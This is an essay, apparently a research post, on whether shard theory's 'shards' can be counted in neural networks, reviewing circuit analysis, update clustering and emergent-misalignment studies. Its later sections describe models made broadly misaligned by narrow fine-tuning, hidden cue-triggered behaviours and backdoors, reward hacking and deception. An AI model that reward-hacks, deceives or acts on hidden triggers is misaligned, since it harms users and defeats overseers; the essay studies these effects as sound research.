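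Bushnaq and colleagues do have a rule for grouping subcomponents into components. They look for the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the network uses, and a setting called α determines how heavily the size of each group counts. For two equally common pieces, and a long list of k groups, they would merge the pieces if

α < [p / (1 − p)] × log₂(k) / 2

Here p is the probability that one piece is important when the other is. Suppose k is 10,000. The rule then merges two pieces if p is above about 43 percent when α is 5, or above about 60 percent when α is 10. Two pieces with a p of 50 percent are therefore one component at the first setting and two at the second. The researchers say they did not tune α very carefully, because the subcomponents were mostly easy to interpret on their own. That was reasonable for their purposes, but anyone who wanted to count shards this way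 would have to defend a value of α.

### Rival circuits for one behaviour

Instead of dividing up the whole network, many researchers start from a particular behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it. There may be more than one such circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logical steps the neurons in each circuit might be carrying out. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per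 circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The 45,543 interpretations are competing descriptions of what six hidden neurons do, not separate computations running side by side, and the usual standards for a good explanation don't favour any one of them. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, so a network that has to do many things may be less ambiguous. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

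Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, as a simple example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone. They are equally small, so there are two minimal circuits. What does help is to intervene on one node at a time and see which circuit responds as the whole network does:

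| What one keeps | Output when X = 1 | After setting A to 0 | After setting B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches every time. Interventions can therefore identify a unique circuit where behaviour alone can't. But the table would be the same whether A and B are two shards that always agree or one shard with a redundant part.

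Several papers from 2026 suggest that larger networks also have rival circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the number of connections. Even 20 connections have more than a million subsets, so many different subsets will have contributions that add up to almost the same total. If the network's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, these small differences don't change it. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that the network relies on each of them when it runs normally.

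*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a related result in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. When the inputs changed but the task stayed the same, the search method found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. The paper calls this "phantom specialization". It is a particular danger for shard theorists because they expect different contexts to activate different shards. An experimenter who found one cheese circuit in mazes where the cheese was close and another in mazes where it was far away might report two cheese shards, even though the two circuits could be interchangeable.

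Rival circuits are not always interchangeable, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own circuits failed a functional test. Differences between circuits may therefore be real in some cases and accidental in others. Before counting two circuits as two shards, an experimenter would need to swap them and check whether the network still behaved the same way.

The amount of ambiguity may also depend on the decision. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in language models from three families and tested every subset of each group on ordinary questions. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the same is true of agents, circuits will be hardest to tell apart when the agent is torn between two options, which is when shard theorists would most like to see two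 shards competing. The results also depended on how neurons were disabled. Setting them to zero and replacing their activations with others gave completely different results for the same neurons.

Some of this ambiguity may be unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation has to be relative to a level of detail chosen beforehand. If matching at any one level were enough for two networks to have the same interpretation, any two networks with the same behaviour would count as the same inside, and there would be no point in examining their internals. The baby's weights, for example, can be described accurately at more than one level. A description that treats grabbing and turning as separate steps has at least two juice circuits, while a coarser one that mentions only "getting juice" may have one.

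## Does the history of reinforcement fix the number of shards?

The second condition in Pope and Turner's definition of a shard is that its computations descend from "similar historical reinforcement events". Neither a list of contexts nor a map of circuits takes this history into account. It helps in some of the cases where contexts failed. The context criterion merges a juice shard and a family shard that are both active in every context, but the baby's sips of juice and her cuddles with her parents were different events. History could also help choose between the lists of juice shards that all produce pulls of 3, 2 and 1. If she learned to grab in one set of episodes and to turn round in a later set, that is some reason to prefer a list with separate entries for juice in front of her and juice behind her.

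To count shards this way, someone has to decide when two reinforcement events are similar. A sip from a pouch and a sip from a cup taste the same but follow different movements, and Pope and Turner don't say whether taste or movement matters more. Comparing the rewards alone isn't enough. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of rewarding a language model at random depends entirely on the training prompts.

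### Drori's definition

In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, the 2025 attempt to turn Pope and Turner's sentence into code, Drori compares what the events did to the network instead of the events themselves. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the weights slightly. This change, called an update, is a list with one number for every weight, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Drori counts two updates as similar if they belong to the same cluster. The whole procedure would go like this:

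1. Treat a contextually activated computation as a direction in the space of weights, as parameter decomposition does.
2. Train the network by reinforcement learning and record the updates.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each update as a sum of a few learned directions. All the updates that use a given direction form a cluster, so one update can belong to several clusters.
4. Call each learned direction a shard.

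Drori called these choices somewhat arbitrary, and he made them to get quickly to something he could program. He added that whoever runs the experiment could call the resulting directions shards "if they feel like it".

He expects three practical obstacles. Storing the updates would take a lot of memory, the autoencoder might have too many weights to train, and it might be impossible to rebuild an update from a reasonably small number of directions, such as the hundred or so that ordinary sparse autoencoders use at once. For example, in a network with a billion weights, each update takes up 4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so 10,000 updates would take up 40 terabytes. An autoencoder with only 1,000 latents would need about 2 trillion weights, because each latent needs a billion in the encoder and another billion in the decoder.

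To save memory, Drori suggests studying only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder alongside the network and keeping only the latest updates. To keep the autoencoder small, he points to the method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), which looks for directions that strongly affect a network's output on some inputs and hardly affect it on others. The method describes each direction with low-rank matrices to save space, and most of its tests were on toy networks. Drori hopes that the third obstacle won't arise, since many people expect reinforcement learning to strengthen or weaken only a few circuits that a language model already has.

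No one appears to have published the experiment since. Even if it worked, the researcher would have to choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, and Leask and colleagues found that this choice largely determines how many latents there are.

A learned direction is also a change to the network rather than a computation in it. Suppose the baby usually gets juice when she grabs, but sometimes squeezes too hard and soaks herself. Getting juice strengthens her grabbing circuit and getting soaked weakens it, so the updates point in opposite directions. Latents in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so the autoencoder would need one latent for strengthening the circuit and another for weakening it. A single reflex would then be two shards by Drori's definition.

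### One, two or four clusters

Clustering also needs a rule for how close two updates must be to belong to the same cluster. For example, four hypothetical updates to a network with only two weights point at 0, 20, 45 and 65 degrees.

| Rule | Limit | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Link any two updates within the limit, and follow the links | 30 degrees | One: {0, 20, 45, 65} |
| Every pair in a cluster must be within the limit | 30 degrees | Two: {0, 20} and {45, 65} |
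| Either rule | 15 degrees | Four |

The gaps between neighbouring updates are 20, 25 and 20 degrees. All are below the 30-degree limit, so the updates link into a single chain, just as similar contexts did. The updates at the two ends are 65 degrees apart, so the stricter rule separates them.

Drori's autoencoder doesn't need an angle limit, but with it, too, the history of reinforcement doesn't fix the number of shards. Two learned directions, at 0 and 65 degrees, can rebuild all four updates exactly, because the two in the middle are sums of those at the ends. Four learned directions also rebuild them exactly, with each update using only one direction. Whether the autoencoder learns two shards or four therefore depends on the dictionary size and on how heavily the researcher penalises using several directions at once.

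Real updates might be much easier to sort. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If updates from related events were within a few degrees of one another and updates from unrelated events were nearly perpendicular, almost any sensible limit would give the same clusters.

### Clustering gradients into quanta

The closest experiment to Drori's came two years earlier, although its network learned by prediction instead of reward. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that what language models learn comes in discrete chunks called quanta. A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. If quanta exist, a network has a definite number of them.

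Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for quanta. The gradient for an example is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction of weight change that would increase the network's error on that example fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the gradient shows roughly how training on that example would change the network. They reasoned that if a model uses the same module for two predictions, the two gradients should be similar.

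They took the smallest of the Pythia language models, with 19 million weights outside its input and output layers, and chose 10,000 tokens to which it correctly gave a probability of at least about 90 percent. They left out tokens it could predict by copying a sequence from earlier in the text, because these were very common and the method had trouble grouping them. They then measured the angle between every pair of gradients and grouped the tokens by spectral clustering, which treats similarities as links of different strengths and tries to cut the weak ones.

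Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, so the examples belonged together even though the correct tokens were different numbers. Most clusters contained examples with the same correct token, but the model usually predicted it for the same reason too. The algorithm wasn't given the skills in advance, so this result is encouraging for anyone who wants to group computations by their effect on the weights.

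However, Michaud and colleagues told the algorithm how many clusters to find. They used 400 for their examples and tried many other numbers when they studied cluster sizes, because it was "unclear a priori" which to use. They also assumed that each prediction relied on a single quantum, though they said this was probably unrealistic. As models get larger, their predictions of most tokens improve at several sizes rather than all at once, which suggests that several quanta contribute to each prediction.

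They also tested the method on a network whose right answer they knew, because they had trained it on 500 separate subtasks, some much more common than others. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones, so they did reflect the subtasks, but the clusters were the wrong sizes. The tenth most common subtask should have been about a twenty-fifth as common as the first, whereas the slope they measured corresponds to about a thirteenth. If clustering distorts the sizes of groups deliberately built into the data, it may not be reliable for groups whose existence is still in doubt.

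Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* later combined quanta with a rival account in one theory, in which data can form either discrete clusters or one dominant continuous surface. In the second case, there would be no correct number of clusters to find.

In reinforcement learning too, how closely gradients align varies between models. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared gradients in two models that learned from automatically checked answers. For a Qwen model, the gradients of easy examples mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.7, meaning they were less than about 46 degrees apart. For a Llama model, the similarities were mostly below 0.6, or more than about 53 degrees apart, and much more evenly spread. Grouping gradients that are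 less than 50 degrees apart would probably put most of Qwen's easy examples in one cluster and scatter Llama's over many, and an even spread offers no obvious place to set the limit.

This method also doesn't track how a network developed. Michaud and colleagues computed all their gradients after training had finished, so they grouped examples by the mechanisms in the final model. Early in training, before those mechanisms existed, the same examples might have pushed the weights in different directions. Grouping computations by origin would require recording gradients throughout training.

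### How much of a network does reinforcement change?

Drori's hope of rebuilding updates from a few directions rests partly on a result that Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning, which used seven algorithms across the models. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

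In two cases, researchers went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed in the first training run. This gave nearly the same network as the first run, with at least 90 percent of the weights matching to within 0.00001 and all of them to within 0.0001. The result suggests, but does not show, that the shards are in these weights.

But the changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix in the network. Even a change to few weights may not be a sum of few directions, since each update could alter a different combination of those weights. The changes to the matrices also had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, which is a problem for the plan to save space with low-rank directions. However, tiny components add as much to rank as large ones, so a low-rank approximation might still capture most of a change.

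Later work suggests that most of the weights that looked unchanged had in fact changed slightly. Language models usually run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent have the same 16-bit value after the step. A change shows up in this format only if it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical reinforcement learning step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take around 26 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up.

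Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had already tested this in *RL's Razor* by repeating their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes the 32-bit updates as nearly dense. Whether the updates form a "small subnetwork" therefore depends partly on how small a change the observer can detect, much as the number of active regions in the baby's pull towards a drink depended on the cut-off.

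Rounding doesn't explain all of the sparsity, however. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured it again with a test that allows for the size of each weight, and found that reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of the weights unchanged. They then compared five networks trained from the same model on different data with different algorithms. In one layer block, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. This extra overlap disappeared when they rotated parts of the starting network without altering what it computed. They concluded that the pretrained network steers visible changes towards particular weights, largely regardless of the data.

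Five different training histories changed many of the same weights, because which weights changed depended heavily on the starting network. This makes it hard to infer a network's history from the location of the changes. It doesn't rule out Drori's method, since two updates can change the same weights in different directions. But the sparsity of the changes gives much less reason to expect a short list of directions than it seemed to in 2025.

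### Same events, different counts

Even with unlimited memory and updates that fell into tidy clusters, the clusters would depend on how the trainer had grouped the events, because an update usually averages many of them. In another invented case, every juice event pushes the weights at 0 degrees and every event with a friendly adult pushes them at 90 degrees. If each update averages one event of each kind, all the updates point at 45 degrees and there is one cluster. If the trainer puts juice events and adult events in separate batches, there are two clusters. With small enough steps, the network ends up almost the same either way, so the clusters would reflect the batching more than the agent.

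Many training programs make the events even harder to separate. Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting weights, bases each step on a running average of gradients, and by default 90 percent of that average carries over from one step to the next.

One could record a separate gradient for each event, as Michaud and colleagues did for each token. This would solve the problem of batches, but one event's gradient can still depend on other events. In GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models to reason, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each answer relative to the group's average. The same correct answer, with the same reward, therefore gets a lot of reinforcement if all the other answers are wrong and none if they are all correct.

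A single history can also build several mechanisms. In the training of Turner's maze agent, every event that strengthened its pursuit of cheese could also have strengthened its habit of heading for the corner. If shards need different reinforcement histories, it is hard to see how this agent could have more than one. A defender of that requirement could divide each episode into stages, with the early steps building the corner habit and the last few building the pursuit of cheese. But they would then need a rule for dividing episodes as well as a rule for grouping them.

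Conversely, different histories can lead to much the same result. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a second model to imitate answers from one that had learned by reinforcement. The imitator learned the new task and kept its old abilities about as well as the original had. They didn't show that the two models worked the same way inside, but a copy of the original's weights would, and it would make the same choices without ever having received a reward itself. Presumably the copy has the same shards as the original, so the relevant history must belong to the weights rather than to the agent using them.

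Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn a great deal before they receive any reward. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that the effect of reinforcement learning is closely tied to what the base model already knows, and cites earlier work in which models showed "Aha moments" before any reinforcement learning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes an active debate over whether reinforcement teaches new strategies or mainly makes existing ones more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that occasional rewards can't take a model beyond the limits of its starting point, but frequent and accurate ones can teach it behaviour it almost never showed before.

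When reward only strengthens a circuit that pretraining built, reinforcement events caused the circuit's strength but not its existence. Pope and Turner's definition doesn't settle whether such a circuit is a shard. One could treat pretraining as reinforcement too, counting each predicted token as an event. Each Pythia model would then have about 300 billion events, which someone would still have to sort into groups of similar events.

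### Shards as family trees

The best reply is that we can group things by their history without dividing them into a fixed number of kinds. Biologists, for example, classify organisms by descent. They group dolphins with cows rather than sharks, even though a dolphin looks more like a shark, because dolphins and cows share a more recent common ancestor. They can be sure of this grouping without knowing how many kinds of animal there are.

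On this view, several of the objections are much weaker. We should expect one history to build several mechanisms, since one ancestor can have many descendants, and Pope and Turner always meant a shard to contain subshards with a shared past. It matters little that pretraining built a circuit before reward strengthened it, because evolution too modifies what already exists. Descent can also explain why two computations that look alike should be treated separately. If one person is kind because kindness brought praise and another because it prevented quarrels, they may behave alike for years and then differently once winning praise and avoiding quarrels require different actions.

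The comparison with mammal species is weaker when two histories strengthen the same circuit. Once two groups of mammals have separated, they mostly stop exchanging genes, so each species has one place in the tree. A network's weights, however, take part in many computations, and every update can alter nearly all of them. If juice and praise both strengthen the baby's reaching, the reaching circuit belongs to two families at once, and a history with many such overlaps is a poor basis for counting shards.

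Even a perfect tree wouldn't give a single number of shards, just as mammals can be correctly counted as one group or as thousands of species. The baby's grabbing and turning may share more of their history with each other than either does with her smiling at adults. If so, that fact about her would justify calling grabbing and turning together "the juice shard". Someone else could still cut the tree closer to the tips and count them as two shards.

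Researchers could test such claims without clustering any updates. They could train a small agent many times from the same starting weights, leave out a different kind of event each time, and see which of its inclinations weaken or never form. If leaving out the juice pouches removed both grabbing and turning but did not affect smiling, that would be good evidence that grabbing and turning belong to the same shard.

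The 15 maze networks are a crude version of this experiment, because they differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be during training. That history clearly affects whether an agent pursues cheese for its own sake. But the pursuit seems to grow stronger as the region where the cheese could be gets larger, and the results don't show at what size the agent goes from having one shard to having two.

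## Do language models carry separate drives for separate contexts?

Researchers have already run a looser version of this experiment on language models. They take copies of one trained model, train each further on a different narrow dataset, and compare what changes. Very few of them mention shards. They write about personas, directions and triggers, so treating their results as evidence about shards is an interpretation. It seems fair, since a direction in a model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely is a decision influence, and we can ask which contexts activate it.

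Shard theory suggests that a lesson taught in one context should mostly change behaviour in similar contexts, but the best-known result of the last two years seems to show the opposite.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment. Its frequency depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the team saw misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

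If learning to write bad code also makes a model give bad medical advice, the two presumably share some machinery. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues looked for it with much the same method Turner's team used to find the cheese vector. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on harmless answers from its average on harmful ones. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), adding this vector to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. Vectors from models with different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, meaning they were less than about 37 degrees apart.

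A single shared direction would count against the idea that each topic has its own shard, but Soligo's team also found vectors for specific kinds of misbehaviour, and signs that parts of the fine-tuned weights specialised in different kinds. Together, these findings could reflect one shard with several subshards, or several shards that usually activate together.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched more widely. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle of GPT-4o, and looked for latents that became more active after the model had learned to give bad advice. They took the 1,000 with the largest increases, steered the model with each one, and selected the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activation separated every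 misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

These ten directions resemble one another more than random latents do, but they are not interchangeable. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Each training set also gave its model a different mixture of misbehaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single latent. This is reasonable evidence for more than one unit but weaker evidence for ten, because that number resulted from the filtering, and a dictionary of another size might have split or merged the latents.

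Most of this work uses fine-tuning on example answers, whereas shard theory is about reinforcement. But Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers in a narrow area, and it too became broadly misaligned. Later work suggests that persona latents are not unique to OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026; a different Vetter from the philosopher) compared four models with public weights before and after fine-tuning. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in normal models and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

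### Does the shared part exist before the lesson?

Nadaf looked for shared structure in a model that had not yet been misaligned. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

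Nadaf then blocked the shared directions throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

These effects are large, but the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson. It may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless adviser at all, which is much more than one drive. When Nadaf blocked the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36 percent. The remaining misalignment may depend on other parts of the network, as some of the mouse's cheese-seeking apparently did. All of these results come from one model with 14 billion weights.

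Different circuits could produce the same direction, so a shared direction doesn't prove a shared mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested for a shared mechanism in three copies of a smaller model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. All the heads in these top-five lists come from six neighbouring layers, which contain 96 heads in total. Three lists of five picked at random from those 96 would have about 0.014 heads in common on average.

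They also replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training set | Misaligned answers before | After replacing five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% |

They also ran the swap needed to show that two circuits are the same. Moving the output of the three common heads from one copy into another restored between 59 and 119 percent of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that the three lessons strengthened largely the same parts of the model. The number of common heads is less informative because it depends on how many top heads are kept. Any two copies shared seven of their top ten heads, so keeping ten heads instead of five would have produced a larger common circuit.

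### Where the sharing stops

The three copies in that experiment had all learned from people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that this similarity in the data was producing the similarity in the models. They rewrote some of the training sets as programming tasks while keeping the content, so that a false claim about blood donation became a function that returned the same false claim. They then compared the misalignment direction from a model trained on ordinary bad medical advice with directions from other models:

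| Compared with bad medical advice | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes, as chat | 0.80 |
| The same medical advice, as code | 0.46 |
| The aesthetic tastes, as code | −0.12 |

The aesthetic preferences, written as chat, gave nearly the same direction as the medical advice written as chat, though the subjects are unrelated. The same medical advice in another format gave a rather different direction. Whether the two medical versions count as sharing a direction again depends on the cut-off.

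Interventions support the same conclusion. In a second model, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medically misaligned model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3 percent. If one unit produced both kinds of misbehaviour, and both directions tracked it, either removal should have reduced the misaligned answers.

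Li and colleagues also measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations. The further a question was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. This resembles the pigeons' generalisation gradient, with distance between activations in place of wavelength. So the effect of narrow fine-tuning fades as the context changes, as a shard theorist would expect, but slowly enough that it can look universal when tested on eight unrelated questions.

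How far a lesson spreads may also depend on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further between subjects when the original model had already learned the task well. It suggests this may be because the model uses the same computations across several subjects for well-learned tasks but handles harder tasks separately in each. If so, a network could have one unit for an easy task and five for a hard one, and practice on the hard task could reduce that number.

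A single misalignment score hides some of these differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The usual eight-question score accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the resulting profiles, which fits the idea of a large common influence. But among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Remeasuring the same model gave differences of only about 0.07. Deception was the most common source of difference between paired models.

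Each combination was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the variety. Other researchers doubt that the phenomenon is stable enough to reveal much about a model's structure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a misaligned model's apparently instant recovery was largely due to the length of the answers in the new training data, and that the evidence for stable internal signatures was limited.

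### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Betley et al. fine-tuned their model only on bad code. Most models are trained on a mix of good and bad examples, and the mixture changes the contexts in which the misbehaviour appears.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were harmless. With 20 percent poisonous recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also behaved normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, some in ways unrelated to recipes.

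The harmless examples need not resemble the harmful ones. In another experiment, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the team added an instruction to write each answer as a piece of Python text, which made the questions look like the coding data, the rate rose to 25 percent. It was still 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which is probably the closest this literature comes to the short definition of a shard.

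Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found something similar in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on tasks to get reward. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later training on human feedback left one such model misaligned only in some contexts. This is the more direct evidence for shard theory, because reward produced the behaviour and further training narrowed the contexts in which it appeared.

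The cues can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 harmless examples. During training, a standing instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When later asked questions in the same format, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time with that instruction and almost never with no instruction. But it also called itself Hitler in many answers when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters. The model evidently treated these two instructions as similar contexts, though a person would consider them opposites, so anyone who lists a shard's contexts by what they mean to people will get the list wrong.

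### Harmless examples that create a drive

In the recipe experiments, harmless data confined a behaviour that harmful data alone would have spread widely. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the harmful data alone did almost nothing and the harmless data produced the behaviour.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Training on a model's output can pass on that model's traits even through unrelated data like this, but a fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72 percent of Michael's ordinary questions in German, and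 none of the other users' questions.

They got the same pattern in quite different settings. The rates below are for questions or images that contain the cue:

| Harmful or odd examples | Cue | Behaviour measured | Alone | With contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from the German-speaking model | "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names of birds | "Michael" | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
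| Cheating on graded tasks | An instruction to satisfy the grading script | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits labelled 7 | A white patch in the corner | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. The task takes up much more of the input than a name does, so linking German to the task requires a smaller change to the model, and training prefers small changes. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the link never shows. Lists for other users rule out the task and leave the name. The fraction of the trait that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

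L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

p is the number of harmful examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean ones match the harmful ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the resistance to changing the model's response to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With those values and 5,000 harmful examples, L is 3 percent without clean data, 63 percent with 5,000 perfectly matching clean examples, and 76 percent with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3 percent.

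The result resembles discrimination training in psychology, and the paper compares it with a standard model of Pavlovian conditioning. For shard theory, it means that a list of the events that taught a behaviour is an incomplete history of that behaviour. The same 5,000 events led to no German in one copy and a reliable habit in another, and the difference was a large number of examples without German.

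Contrast in the training data therefore does seem to make the boundaries between behaviours clearer. It helps determine which feature of a situation a behaviour depends on, whether by narrowing a broad habit or by creating one with a definite trigger. But contrast isn't always necessary. A second model learned to answer only Michael in German from 50,000 or more harmful lists with no clean ones, which the regression can't explain. The boundaries are also still gradual. In the cheating experiment, 9.5 percent of answers were misaligned under a new instruction that resembled the original, about midway between the rate under the original instruction and the 4.5 percent under a normal one.

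A boundary in behaviour also doesn't show that the model has separate parts inside. The fish model and the code model could each have the same misaligned persona with a different trigger. One could test whether the direction Nadaf found, or the three heads Haseeb and Tahir found, carry the misbehaviour in both models. Clarke and colleagues also trained one model to link five names to five languages. That model would have five shards by the context criterion, but a single mechanism that looks up the language for each name would produce the same behaviour.

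### A model's own values and values on request

Two other studies looked inside models for values directly, and both found overlapping parts.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a model that expresses a value unprompted uses the same mechanism as one that has instructions to express it. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence and power. For each value they made one vector from answers that expressed it spontaneously and another from answers written under instructions, and added them to a model with 7 billion weights. Then they subtracted from each vector the part that pointed along the other and tried again. The gains below are averages over ten values and five languages:

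| Vector | Gain on a six-point questionnaire | Gain in free answers, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous, without the common part | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Instructed | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Instructed, without the common part | 1.62 | 0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the spontaneous vector kept 27 percent of its effect and the instructed one kept 73 percent, so most of the spontaneous mechanism seems to be part of the instructed one, but not the other way round. In free answers, both kept about half. The overlap therefore varies with the test and with which vector is measured, even for one model and one pair of vectors.

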